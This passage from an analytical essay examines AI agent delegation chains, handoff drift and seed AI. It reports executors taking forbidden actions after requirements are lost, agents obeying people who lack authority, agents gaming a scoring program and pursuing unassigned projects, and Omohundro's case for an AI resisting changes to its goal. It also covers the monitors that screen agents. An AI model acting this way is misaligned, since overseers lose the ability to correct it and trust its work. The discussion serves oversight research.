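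Shared context changes the calculation more fundamentally, because the last agent can read the operator's original message instead of relying on nine retellings of it. An agent that worked only from the original and misread 5% of such messages would be right 95% of the time, however long the chain. Most agents will also need to know what the earlier ones decided, so the real figure would probably fall between 95% and the figure for a chain that relies only on retellings.

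The 60% figure for a chain of ten assumes that the agents make mistakes independently, but copies of one model are likely to misread the same instructions. In the extreme case, where every copy reads a given instruction the same way, the chain gets it right 95% of the time. But a copy that acts as checker will then make the same mistake as the agent it checks, so it won't correct the error. Using different models makes the checks more useful, but also gives the chain more separate ways to go wrong.

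### Experiments on handoffs

In real chains, some parts of a message survive much better than others. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents that share office work, 137 of the 146 summaries that agents wrote at the first handoff (93.8%) left out the words that showed how unsure the manager was. But the scope of the task changed in at most 3.3% of cases at any handoff. In one recorded run, an approval that nobody had given took shape over five handoffs. In one set of 150 runs, signs of drift appeared in 96, and in 60 of those the system's checks stopped the problem before it reached the customer.

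Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens to requirements in a handoff. In one task, an agent has to send a summary to an outside company before a deadline, but security hasn't approved it yet. A reviewer with all the information correctly identifies the missing approval as a reason to stop. A second step then writes a handoff for a separate executor, which chooses what to do without seeing the full policy. The main experiment, with 1,296 runs and six model configurations, varied how the handoff treated the requirement.

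| How the handoff treated the requirement | Weakened or lost it | Executor took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left it for someone else to own | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly described the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Absorbed it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |

Mention of the missing approval often stayed in the text, but as a detail to note rather than a reason to wait, so an executor could report it and send the summary anyway.

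The researchers then replayed 64 of the handoffs through two executors. Without repair, the executors took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full requirement reduced this to zero, and telling the executors to check for authorization, without repairing the handoffs, reduced it to 1.6%. In that last case, an operator who looked only at the final action would think the chain had preserved her requirement, when it had been lost and the executor had avoided the forbidden action by checking for authorization.

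These percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary handoffs fail, because Sun and colleagues chose conditions likely to weaken the requirement and simulated the handoffs with several steps inside a single model response. Under its default policy, the executor also didn't treat caveats alone as an obstacle, which would have increased the number of forbidden actions. The experiment is better evidence of the effects of a weakened handoff.

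*AppSci-Bench* (2026) covers a more ordinary setting by testing whether AI systems can build other AI agents. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, gathers the requirements and has a sub-agent write the code. The study tracked the exact names of the data fields that the program had to use, because it is easy to check whether a message contains them. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a name and never passed it on. The true rate may be higher, since the study recorded a coding error instead when a detail arrived after the code was written. Most of these omissions occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Harder builds might have caused both the omissions and the low scores. The 9.9% can't replace the 5% in the formula, because it is a rate per build and a build can include several handoffs.

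How much content survives a chain of handoffs depends heavily on the model. In the relay experiments in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to rewrite the handoff in full. After six handoffs, weak models had preserved 18 to 37 percentage points less of the content than strong ones. The gap between the best and worst message formats was only 2.3 points with strong models, but 20.5 points with weak ones.

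The signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues recommend don't solve this problem. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) points out that a signature on a handoff isn't evidence that its content matches what the user wanted. B could sign a message calling the security approval a formality, and A could confirm that B sent it.

### Rules for instructors in the middle

Human agents have long delegated work to agents of their own, and the law covers this arrangement. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a *subagent* in section 3.15 as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for a principal. The appointing agent needs authority to make the appointment and remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The subagent is an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal.

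Suppose a shop owner hires a manager to renovate the shop, and the manager hires an electrician as a subagent. The electrician takes daily instructions from the manager, but he also owes loyalty to the owner. He can't secretly help the manager overcharge her and then say he was only following instructions. If the owner tells him to stop, it would be strange for the manager to overrule her, since the manager's authority over the job came from her.

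This rule, too, applies to AI chains only by analogy, since a program can't legally be an agent. Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook on agency law that this is true even when the program serves as an intermediary.

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, a party's authority depends on its role in the conversation, not on whether it is a human or an AI. A Claude model that directs other copies of Claude has the authority of an operator (in Anthropic's narrower sense of a business or individual building on Claude), a user, or both. The copies should treat its messages as instructions, within the limits that Anthropic sets for everyone. The directing model should treat any instructions in the results they send back as information. Claude doesn't have to obey an AI agent that takes part in the conversation without such a role.

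This matters when two agents assign each other work. If A directs B and B asks for simpler code, A should consider simplifying it in light of what the operator wants. Only A's requests count as orders, even though the exchange might look the same if B directed A.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow a "chain of command" when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists the company, developers and users as sources of instructions, and says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule from the first version (2024) under which models treat instructions in a tool's output as information by default. Together, these rules suggest that an AI instructor's authority depends on how its message arrives, so a model applying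 them doesn't need to know whether a person wrote the message. An AI's message would carry the user's authority if it arrived in the user's position, but no authority if it arrived in a tool's output.

Another approach is to build the limits into the software that controls access. In June 2026, Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, proposed a system in which an agent may use a resource only if it can trace its permission back to a human user who has access. In simplified notation, agent *a* may view resource *r* when

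*a* ∈ Scope(*r*) ∩ Chain(*r*).

Scope(*r*) contains the agents with an active session in the part of the organization that *r* belongs to. Chain(*r*) contains the agents that a user with access to *r* has authorized, either directly or through other agents. The user can limit this authorization to certain resources, conditions or times. She can also set a maximum depth *K*, the number of times agents may pass the authorization on. If she authorizes agent A with *K* = 0, A can't pass it on, while with *K* = 1, A can authorize B but B can't authorize C.

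Suppose the operator gives A access to her code for eight hours with *K* = 1. When the time is up, A drops out of Chain(*r*) and B drops out with it, so neither can open the code. Ibrahim and Li prove that the method keeps people's existing permissions intact, and they measure its speed on large artificial sets of permissions. The method controls what agents can reach, not what they think they are supposed to do there, so C could have exactly the right permissions when it deletes the product reviews.

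### Three answers to whose objective it is

These rules suggest three ways to decide whose objective C is pursuing:

- The *nearest-instructor rule* assigns it to whoever gave C the task.
- The *first-human rule* assigns it to the person whose instruction started the chain.
- The *revoker rule* assigns it to whoever can still cancel the task.

| Rule | Ordinary chain | Operator has stopped looking | No human asked for the work |
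|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest instructor | B | B | The agent that assigned the task, or nobody for the agent that had the idea |
| First human | Operator | Operator | Nobody |
| Revoker | Operator, along with A and B while they can cancel it | Operator, if she can still cancel it | Anyone outside who can cancel it, such as an agent's owner |

The nearest-instructor rule is easy for an agent to follow, because C only needs to know B, and it is a reasonable default for deciding what to do next. But it implies that C did its job perfectly when it deleted the reviews, since B had asked for exactly that kind of change. The rule also requires some way to tell who is entitled to give instructions. Shapira and colleagues had 20 researchers spend two weeks looking for weaknesses in their agents. In some cases, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and unsafe practices spread from one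 agent to another. The study collected individual failures and didn't measure how common they are.

The first-human rule explains why deleting the reviews was a mistake. The operator wanted more completed purchases, and her wishes are still the standard, even three steps down the chain. Ferreira's mandate account similarly allows the immediate delegator and the ultimate principal to be different parties. But C may never see the operator's instruction, so it can't always use her wishes to guide its work.

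The revoker rule identifies who has control. In an ordinary chain, several parties can cancel C's task, but the operator has the most power because she can also cancel A's and B's. Section 3.15 combines elements of all three rules, since the subagent answers to both the appointing agent and the original principal, and responsibility passes back up the chain.

The rules conflict because they use different senses of "external". The task usually comes from the nearest instructor. The first human supplies the standard and the purpose, and whoever can revoke the task has the authority. In a simple case, one person fills all these roles, so the rules give the same result.

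### When the human stops looking

Suppose the operator moves to another department and stops reading A's reports. For six months A keeps finding things to improve and assigning them to B and C.

Under the nearest-instructor rule nothing has changed, so the rule is a poor way to detect the problem. Under the first-human rule the work is still hers, and the agents can indeed still fail her. But as A builds each new task on the results of the last, her original wishes are less and less likely to guide the work. If each new task is in effect another handoff with a 0.95 chance of preserving her intent, that chance falls to 0.36 after 20 tasks.

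Under the revoker rule, the objective remains external because she could still end the project with one message. This is little reassurance, because she has no reason to send that message if she doesn't know what the agents are doing. She may also have asked another agent to read the reports for her, in which case her supervision itself depends on an agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn about people who have formal authority over a chain of agents without meaningful control of it, and end up mainly taking the blame when something goes wrong.

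Legally, a principal who stops paying attention is still the principal. Under the American Law Institute's rules, even a principal's death ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. But six months of unread reports might count as a change in circumstances that ends the agent's authority. A simpler solution is to give the authorization an end date, as Ibrahim and Li's system allows. If the operator has to renew it every month, the agents stop when she doesn't.

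### When no human asked for the work

Someone has to build and start the first agent, so every chain of agents has some human cause. But a chain may be doing work that nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI coordinated on activity that nobody had assigned.

Suppose a shop and a supplier each ask an AI agent to settle an invoice between them. While the agents exchange messages, one mentions that its records are badly organized, and the other offers to write a tool to tidy them. Soon they are assigning each other parts of a project that neither company asked for.

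The nearest-instructor rule gives an answer for each part of the tool, but none for the agent that first suggested it. The first-human rule gives no answer unless we go back to the companies' original instructions, which have nothing to do with the tool. Ibrahim and Li's system would stop the agents from reaching files outside their invoice permissions, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them from using their existing access for other work.

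The revoker rule does give an answer, because each company can order its own agent to stop. Neither can stop the other's, so two outside parties each control half of the project. If a company's only power were to shut its agent down completely, Ferreira would count that as ownership, not a mandate.

The tool's origin is therefore self-chosen, but authority over it is external for as long as the companies can cancel it. Its standard may be self-chosen too, since neither company has any wishes about the tool and the agents decide between themselves whether it is good enough. The companies' general rules still apply, so the agents would be wrong to leak customer records while building it. But we can recognize the project as self-chosen only if we consider the two agents together, because each did nearly all of its work at someone else's request.

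## Whether the distinction still separates optimization loops from seed AI

The two invoice agents ended up with a project of their own, but nobody would call them a seed AI, because tidying records doesn't make them any better at improving themselves. Suppose instead that an AI company tells a group of agents to "make our next model better". The following argument seems to show that these agents have already crossed the line:

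1. What sets a seed AI apart from an optimization loop is that it chooses its own objectives.
2. An agent with an open-ended instruction settles its own success criterion, and so chooses its own objective.
3. Agents with an open-ended instruction to improve AI are therefore on the seed-AI side of the line.

If this is right, companies may have moved from tools to seed AI just by writing vaguer prompts.

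An agent clearly doesn't become a seed AI just by choosing its own objectives. Nachkov and colleagues built a small agent that wrote its own tasks run after run, and it mostly produced calculators. This isn't a problem for the argument, which covers only agents that work on improving AI. It is harder to say whether a seed AI has to choose its own objectives.

### The seed AI that keeps its goal

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), an early book-length treatment of how a self-improving AI could stay benevolent, divides an AI's goals into supergoals and subgoals. The AI pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will serve a supergoal. Self-improvement is a subgoal, since a more capable AI can do more for its supergoal. The AI would constantly invent subgoals, including which part of its own code to work on next, but its programmers would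 supply the supergoal.

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats what the programmers tell it about the supergoal as evidence of what they were trying to describe, so it can find out that they described it badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a similar approach with their robot 15 years later. The AI's beliefs about its supergoal can change a great deal, but the standard for whether they are correct stays outside the AI.

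In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out for itself what was worth doing. He later rejected this view, but even while he held it, he expected the AI to discover the right objective rather than make one up.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a self-improving system would tend to keep its goal even if nobody designed it to. One of his examples is an agent that loves books. If someone altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy the books it now wants to save. The agent judges the alteration by the goal it has at the moment, so it has a strong reason to prevent it. Let *U* be the agent's current *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it, and let *V* be some other utility function. For an agent that predicts the results of its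 choices well,

E[*U* | the agent pursues *U*] ≥ E[*U* | the agent pursues *V*],

where E stands for the expected value. In other words, an agent that wants *U* can't normally expect to get more of it by wanting something else. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might adopt a taste for revenge, for example, so that others would believe its threats.

In these texts, the idea of a self-improving AI always included choosing intermediate objectives but not final ones. If "objectives" means final objectives, the argument's opening claim is false of the classical seed AI.

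The claim is more defensible if it is about authority, meaning who can change the objective. Omohundro's agent would also resist other people's attempts to change its goal, so programmers could write that goal and then lose the power to revise it. AlphaEvolve's users don't risk losing control of *h* in this way. But this contrast would be the same no matter who had thought of the objective.

Omohundro's argument may also describe today's agents poorly, because it assumes an agent with a definite utility function and a good grasp of consequences. When Menon and colleagues rewrote their agents' objective partway through a simulation, the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one.

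### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in 2003, shows how far self-modification can go while the objective stays put. It has a program that acts in some environment and receives rewards, and a *proof searcher* that looks for mathematical proofs about that program. The searcher starts from axioms describing the machine's hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. In simplified notation, this function is

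*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + ... + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env*],

where *s* is the machine's current state, including its code, *Env* is the environment, *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present time *t*, and *T* is the end of the machine's life. The machine wants as much total reward as possible in the time it has left. It rewrites itself like this:

1. The searcher produces a candidate rewrite, which may change any part of the software, including the searcher.
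2. It tries to prove that *u* will be higher if the machine makes the rewrite now than if it keeps searching.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite. Otherwise, the search goes on.

The value of searching further includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a successful proof also establishes that the machine shouldn't wait for one.

Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 500 if it keeps searching. One rewrite would speed up its planning and raise the total to 520, after allowing for the time the change takes. The machine accepts this rewrite if the searcher can prove the gain. Another rewrite would replace the utility function with one that gives the highest score for doing nothing. Doing nothing would score 10,000 under the new function but only 40 under the current one, so the machine would not accept the rewrite. It could accept a change to its stored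 utility function only if the current function favored the change.

The machine may rewrite all of its own software, but its objective comes from outside, as AlphaEvolve's does. A distinction based on self-chosen objectives would group the two together, which is odd for a test meant to identify seed AI.

### Whether a system with fixed aims would stall

A defender of the distinction could reply that real research doesn't work like this. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself by trying to score higher on SWE-bench, and Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that models went from low single digits to saturating that benchmark in two years. Once every new version gets nearly everything right, good and better rewrites receive almost the same score. To keep improving, the system then needs a harder target, and it must either rely on people to choose one each time or choose its own objectives.

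This is a good objection to a loop with one fixed benchmark. But a system can replace its benchmark without changing its final objective, just as a student who finishes one chemistry textbook and picks a harder one still wants to learn chemistry. The new benchmark is a subgoal or a specification of the same objective, and the classical seed AI could freely choose its subgoals and specifications.

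Some fixed criteria also stay useful for a long time. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes how the company has long tracked its models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. The logarithm of perplexity is

−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | earlier text),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. Over the same period, researchers wore out one set of ordinary benchmarks after another.

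Perplexity doesn't capture every improvement, though. Reasoning step by step makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a loop that optimized only perplexity would not have favored it. People recognized its value because they wanted capable models and not just good predictions. A self-improving system would also need some way to recognize such improvements, which counts in favor of letting it revise its criteria. It would still be revising them to serve a broader aim, which its designers could have supplied.

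People can also do the redirecting themselves without bringing progress to a halt. Suppose setting directions takes up a share *h* of all the work in AI research, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process, the whole runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times as fast. If *h* is 5% and *k* is 10, that is 6.9 times. If *k* is 100, it is 16.8 times, and it can never exceed 20. Anthropic puts direction-setting in the single digits as a percentage of the work, so a choice of 5% is reasonable for illustration. The share could grow, however, if agents produce more ideas than people can sort through. Anthropic says that its employees already have far more ideas and projects than they have the capacity to pursue, and that human code review has become a bottleneck.

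A system that can't redirect its own research would therefore be limited by how fast people can redirect it, but it wouldn't necessarily stall.

### Settling a criterion under someone else's standard

Agents told to "make our next model better" have to decide what "better" means. If they decide it means higher scores on difficult programming problems and train the model accordingly, they have chosen a success criterion that nobody gave them.

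The agents could still be wrong about what counts as better. If the new model programs brilliantly but lies to its users, the company will rightly say that it isn't better, because honesty was always part of what the company wanted. In Dworkin's terms, the agents have weak discretion here. They may have strong discretion over a few matters, such as whether the model should improve more at chemistry or at law, if nothing in the company's plans favors either. In that case they choose part of the objective, though the company still benefits from their work and can cancel it.

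These agents therefore choose their own objective in some senses but not in others, and the same is true of a seed AI.

| Sense | Classical seed AI | Agents told to "make our next model better" |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Programmers for the final goal, the AI for its subgoals | Company for "better", agents for much of the detail |
| Authority | Programmers at first, perhaps nobody once the AI can protect its goal | Company |
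| Standard | The original goal, or what its programmers meant by it | Company, except where it has no view |
| Purpose | Depends on the goal it was given | Company |

Optimization loops and seed AI are most alike in where their objectives come from, since both fill in much that nobody specified. If devising intermediate objectives is enough to make a system a seed AI, the agents qualify. But so does a coding agent that makes a three-step plan to improve its own error messages, and the conclusion is no longer very interesting. If a seed AI must be free of other people's authority or standards, the agents mostly don't qualify. The argument that the agents are seed AI seems strong because it starts with the second, stricter meaning of "self-chosen" and switches to the first halfway through.

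### What developers say people still decide

AI companies have begun to publish how much of their research they leave to agents. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that an engineer can hand Claude an underspecified problem, so people no longer need to supply the method, only the goal. It added that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

Anthropic illustrates this with the work it gives employees as they gain experience. A new engineer might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one investigates why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An agent investigating the network has a lot of freedom in how it works, but a clear way to tell whether it has succeeded. If someone asked Claude what the team should build, it would have to propose the objective itself. But a proposal that ignored the company's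 plans would be a bad answer, so Claude would still be choosing an objective under a standard the company had set.

A check Anthropic ran alongside its next-step comparison supports its caution about Claude's judgment. In 127 moments where the researcher's choice had already been strong, a Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview's rate in the main comparison was 64%.

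#### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published more systematic figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than 60 tasks, such as monitoring training runs, and rates how far AI has automated each one. (O\*NET is a database that economists use to divide jobs into tasks.)

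| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
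| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found from Slack messages and other work records that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5.

Anthropic rated its own company using its own models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, the rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artifact of the method, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

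The index also does not measure who sets objectives, though it is easy to misread that way. In Mint's account, an AI at level 5 would identify a problem, then devise, test and deploy a solution. But Epoch AI's wording requires only that the AI do the task with little or no human involvement, and does not specify who picked the task. An agent that restarts failed training runs all night could reach Epoch AI's level 5 while doing exactly what an engineer told it to do. An AI that suggested a new line of research during a brainstorm might rate only level 1, even if the company then worked on its idea for a year.

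Level 4 is similarly ambiguous. "Find out why this run crashed" and "find something worth studying" are both high-level requests, but the second lets the agent set far more of the objective. The 26% could consist almost entirely of requests like the first. Learning more would require separate figures for the tasks in which researchers choose directions.

#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has provided a little of that information. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set its priorities, choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and make the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

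"Well-defined" leaves an agent less to decide than Anthropic's "underspecified". OpenAI also sorted its agents' activity by the research phases in Epoch AI's framework, which begins with choosing research directions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agent use grew across the stages of research between January and August, but high-level planning remained rare.

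In a follow-up with data up to October, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Agents may do well at monitoring partly because it has a fairly clear criterion, though it may also be easier.

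These statements could be true even if agents have a good deal of influence over direction, since people can judge only the results they see. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's researchers got 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. A researcher with that much help may decide what to study but never learn about most of the choices her agents made.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, broadly agrees with the companies in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews. Staff told METR, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and not through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic redacted most of the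 evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

### Three views of the line

Someone who thinks the distinction still holds could give up the claim about intermediate objectives and base the distinction on who sets the final standard. On this view, a system remains a tool, however much detail it fills in, as long as someone outside it decides what counts as failure and can enforce that decision. That condition holds for AlphaEvolve, the research agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, and an assistant who plans her manager's whole week. Under this test, the companies could watch specifically for agents that pick problems without answering to anyone.

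The view is weak because it no longer describes seed AI. The Gödel machine follows a standard that its designers wrote, and Yudkowsky's AI follows what its programmers meant. Both would count as tools, while an unsupervised chatbot that wrote pointless programs for its own amusement would not. The distinction usefully separates systems that people control from systems that they don't, but a seed AI could be either kind.

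Others may think that the difference is **a matter of degree**. A research director might, for example, choose her team's projects from a list that an agent prepares. In January the agent offers her ten ideas and she often adds her own. By June she picks from its top three, and by December she approves its first choice 98% of the time. She never handed over the decision, and there was no particular month in which the agent took it over. The index rose over six months with no single point at which Claude began to "lead" the company's research, which is at least consistent with this kind of change.

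The example is convincing about who comes up with objectives, but less so about who has authority over them. If the director can still reject projects, the 2% she refuses may matter more than the 98% she approves, particularly if she refuses the dangerous ones. A single scale from 0 to 100% would hide that. So the difference is probably a matter of degree in several respects, and a system can change in one without changing in another.

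Someone who thinks this is the wrong line to draw can point to the word "recursively" in the definition of seed AI and argue that a runaway process depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. OpenAI's perplexity essay makes a related argument that the usual focus on "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI does everything without human oversight, misses a sudden change that could come from AI's contribution to research on pretraining algorithms alone. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.) The essay considers a flood of such algorithmic advances conceivable as soon as 2027. People could still be setting every research priority if that happened.

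METR's findings support this view. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, although the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Yet AI still couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Research can evidently speed up a lot before agents choose its objectives.

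This last view is the most convincing of the three for deciding what counts as a seed AI, because it keeps to the feature that made the idea important. Who sets the objectives can still matter, since two equally fast processes could differ in whether anyone can still correct their course, and most people would care a great deal about that.

### Other places to draw it

If self-chosen objectives don't mark the boundary, something else might. The table applies three candidates to systems discussed so far.

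| System | Who can change the criterion? | Do improvements feed back into the choice of criteria? | Would it continue if nobody renewed the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | User | No | Yes, until its budget ran out |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | No | Yes, with less and less to gain |
| Gödel machine | The machine, if its current utility function favors the change | Only if its current utility function favors it | Yes, for its whole life |
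| Research agents at AI companies | Company | Partly | Probably only until they finished their tasks |
| Yudkowsky's seed AI | Programmers, through their corrections, and the AI as it learns what they meant | Yes, as the AI comes to understand its supergoal better | Yes |

#### Who can change the criterion

This is the easiest of the three to check, because an engineer can find out which accounts have permission to edit an evaluation program. It would also catch a fully self-referential system modifying its own evaluation, which Zhang and colleagues mention in *Hyperagents* as possible in principle.

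Permissions don't capture everything. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment gamed their scoring program without editing it. A company may also have authority over far more work than it can review. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An online monitor checked all their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. Anthropic can change what any of these agents is working on, but it will often have to rely on software to detect when it should.

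#### Whether improvements feed back into the criteria

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, improvements to the agent make it better at rewriting itself but not at choosing its objective. A system that also improved its own criteria would be more fully recursive.

A Claude model already reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can merge, and Claude models decide which coding sessions count as successes in the company's statistics. When Anthropic trains a better Claude, the model evaluating the work changes too. People still decide what the reviewer looks for, such as bugs and security flaws.

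Feedback of this kind can correct mistakes or amplify them. Suppose a model's idea of good work differs slightly from what people want, by an amount *d*<sub>0</sub>, and each generation trains its successor in a way that multiplies the difference by *g*. After *n* generations the difference is

*d*<sub>*n*</sub> = *d*<sub>0</sub> *g*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *d*<sub>0</sub> is 1% and *g* is 1.3, the difference is nearly 14% after ten generations. If people find and remove 30% of it each generation, *g* falls to 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the difference shrinks to about 0.4%. The numbers are invented, and real differences in values can't be measured on a single scale, but the example shows why a small amount of outside correction can matter so much in a recursive process. SERA's designers relied on the same kind of correction when they trained it to write rubrics and checked the rubrics against real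 results.

Feedback into the criteria is the marker closest to what was distinctive about seed AI, but it is an imperfect fit. The Gödel machine improves itself recursively and may never change its criterion. Such feedback therefore works better as a sign that people may lose their influence over a self-improving system than as a requirement for self-improvement.

#### Whether the loop would continue by itself

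If everyone at an AI company left for a month with the computers running, an ordinary optimization loop would keep going, and so would a scheduled backup. Continuing to run unattended is therefore a poor test of whether a system is seed AI.

A more informative question is what the system would do after finishing its current job. AlphaEvolve would keep looking for better programs for the same problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine would keep rewriting itself for a benchmark it had nearly exhausted. A seed AI would detect that the benchmark was no longer useful, choose another and keep improving. Research agents at today's companies would probably finish their assigned tasks and stop, unless someone had given them a standing instruction to look for more tasks.

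That exception matters because adding such an instruction takes one sentence. Agents told to "keep finding ways to improve our models" could work through the holiday on projects nobody had thought of, and their objective would still be external in authority as long as someone could stop them when people got back. The company could try this for a weekend, with limits on what the agents can access or change, and then check what they chose to work on and whether they got better at it. If they spent the time on something like the calculators, the instruction alone wouldn't have made them a seed AI. If they found useful problems, solved them and used the results to find better ones, there would be good reason to think they were a seed AI, even though a person wrote the instruction.
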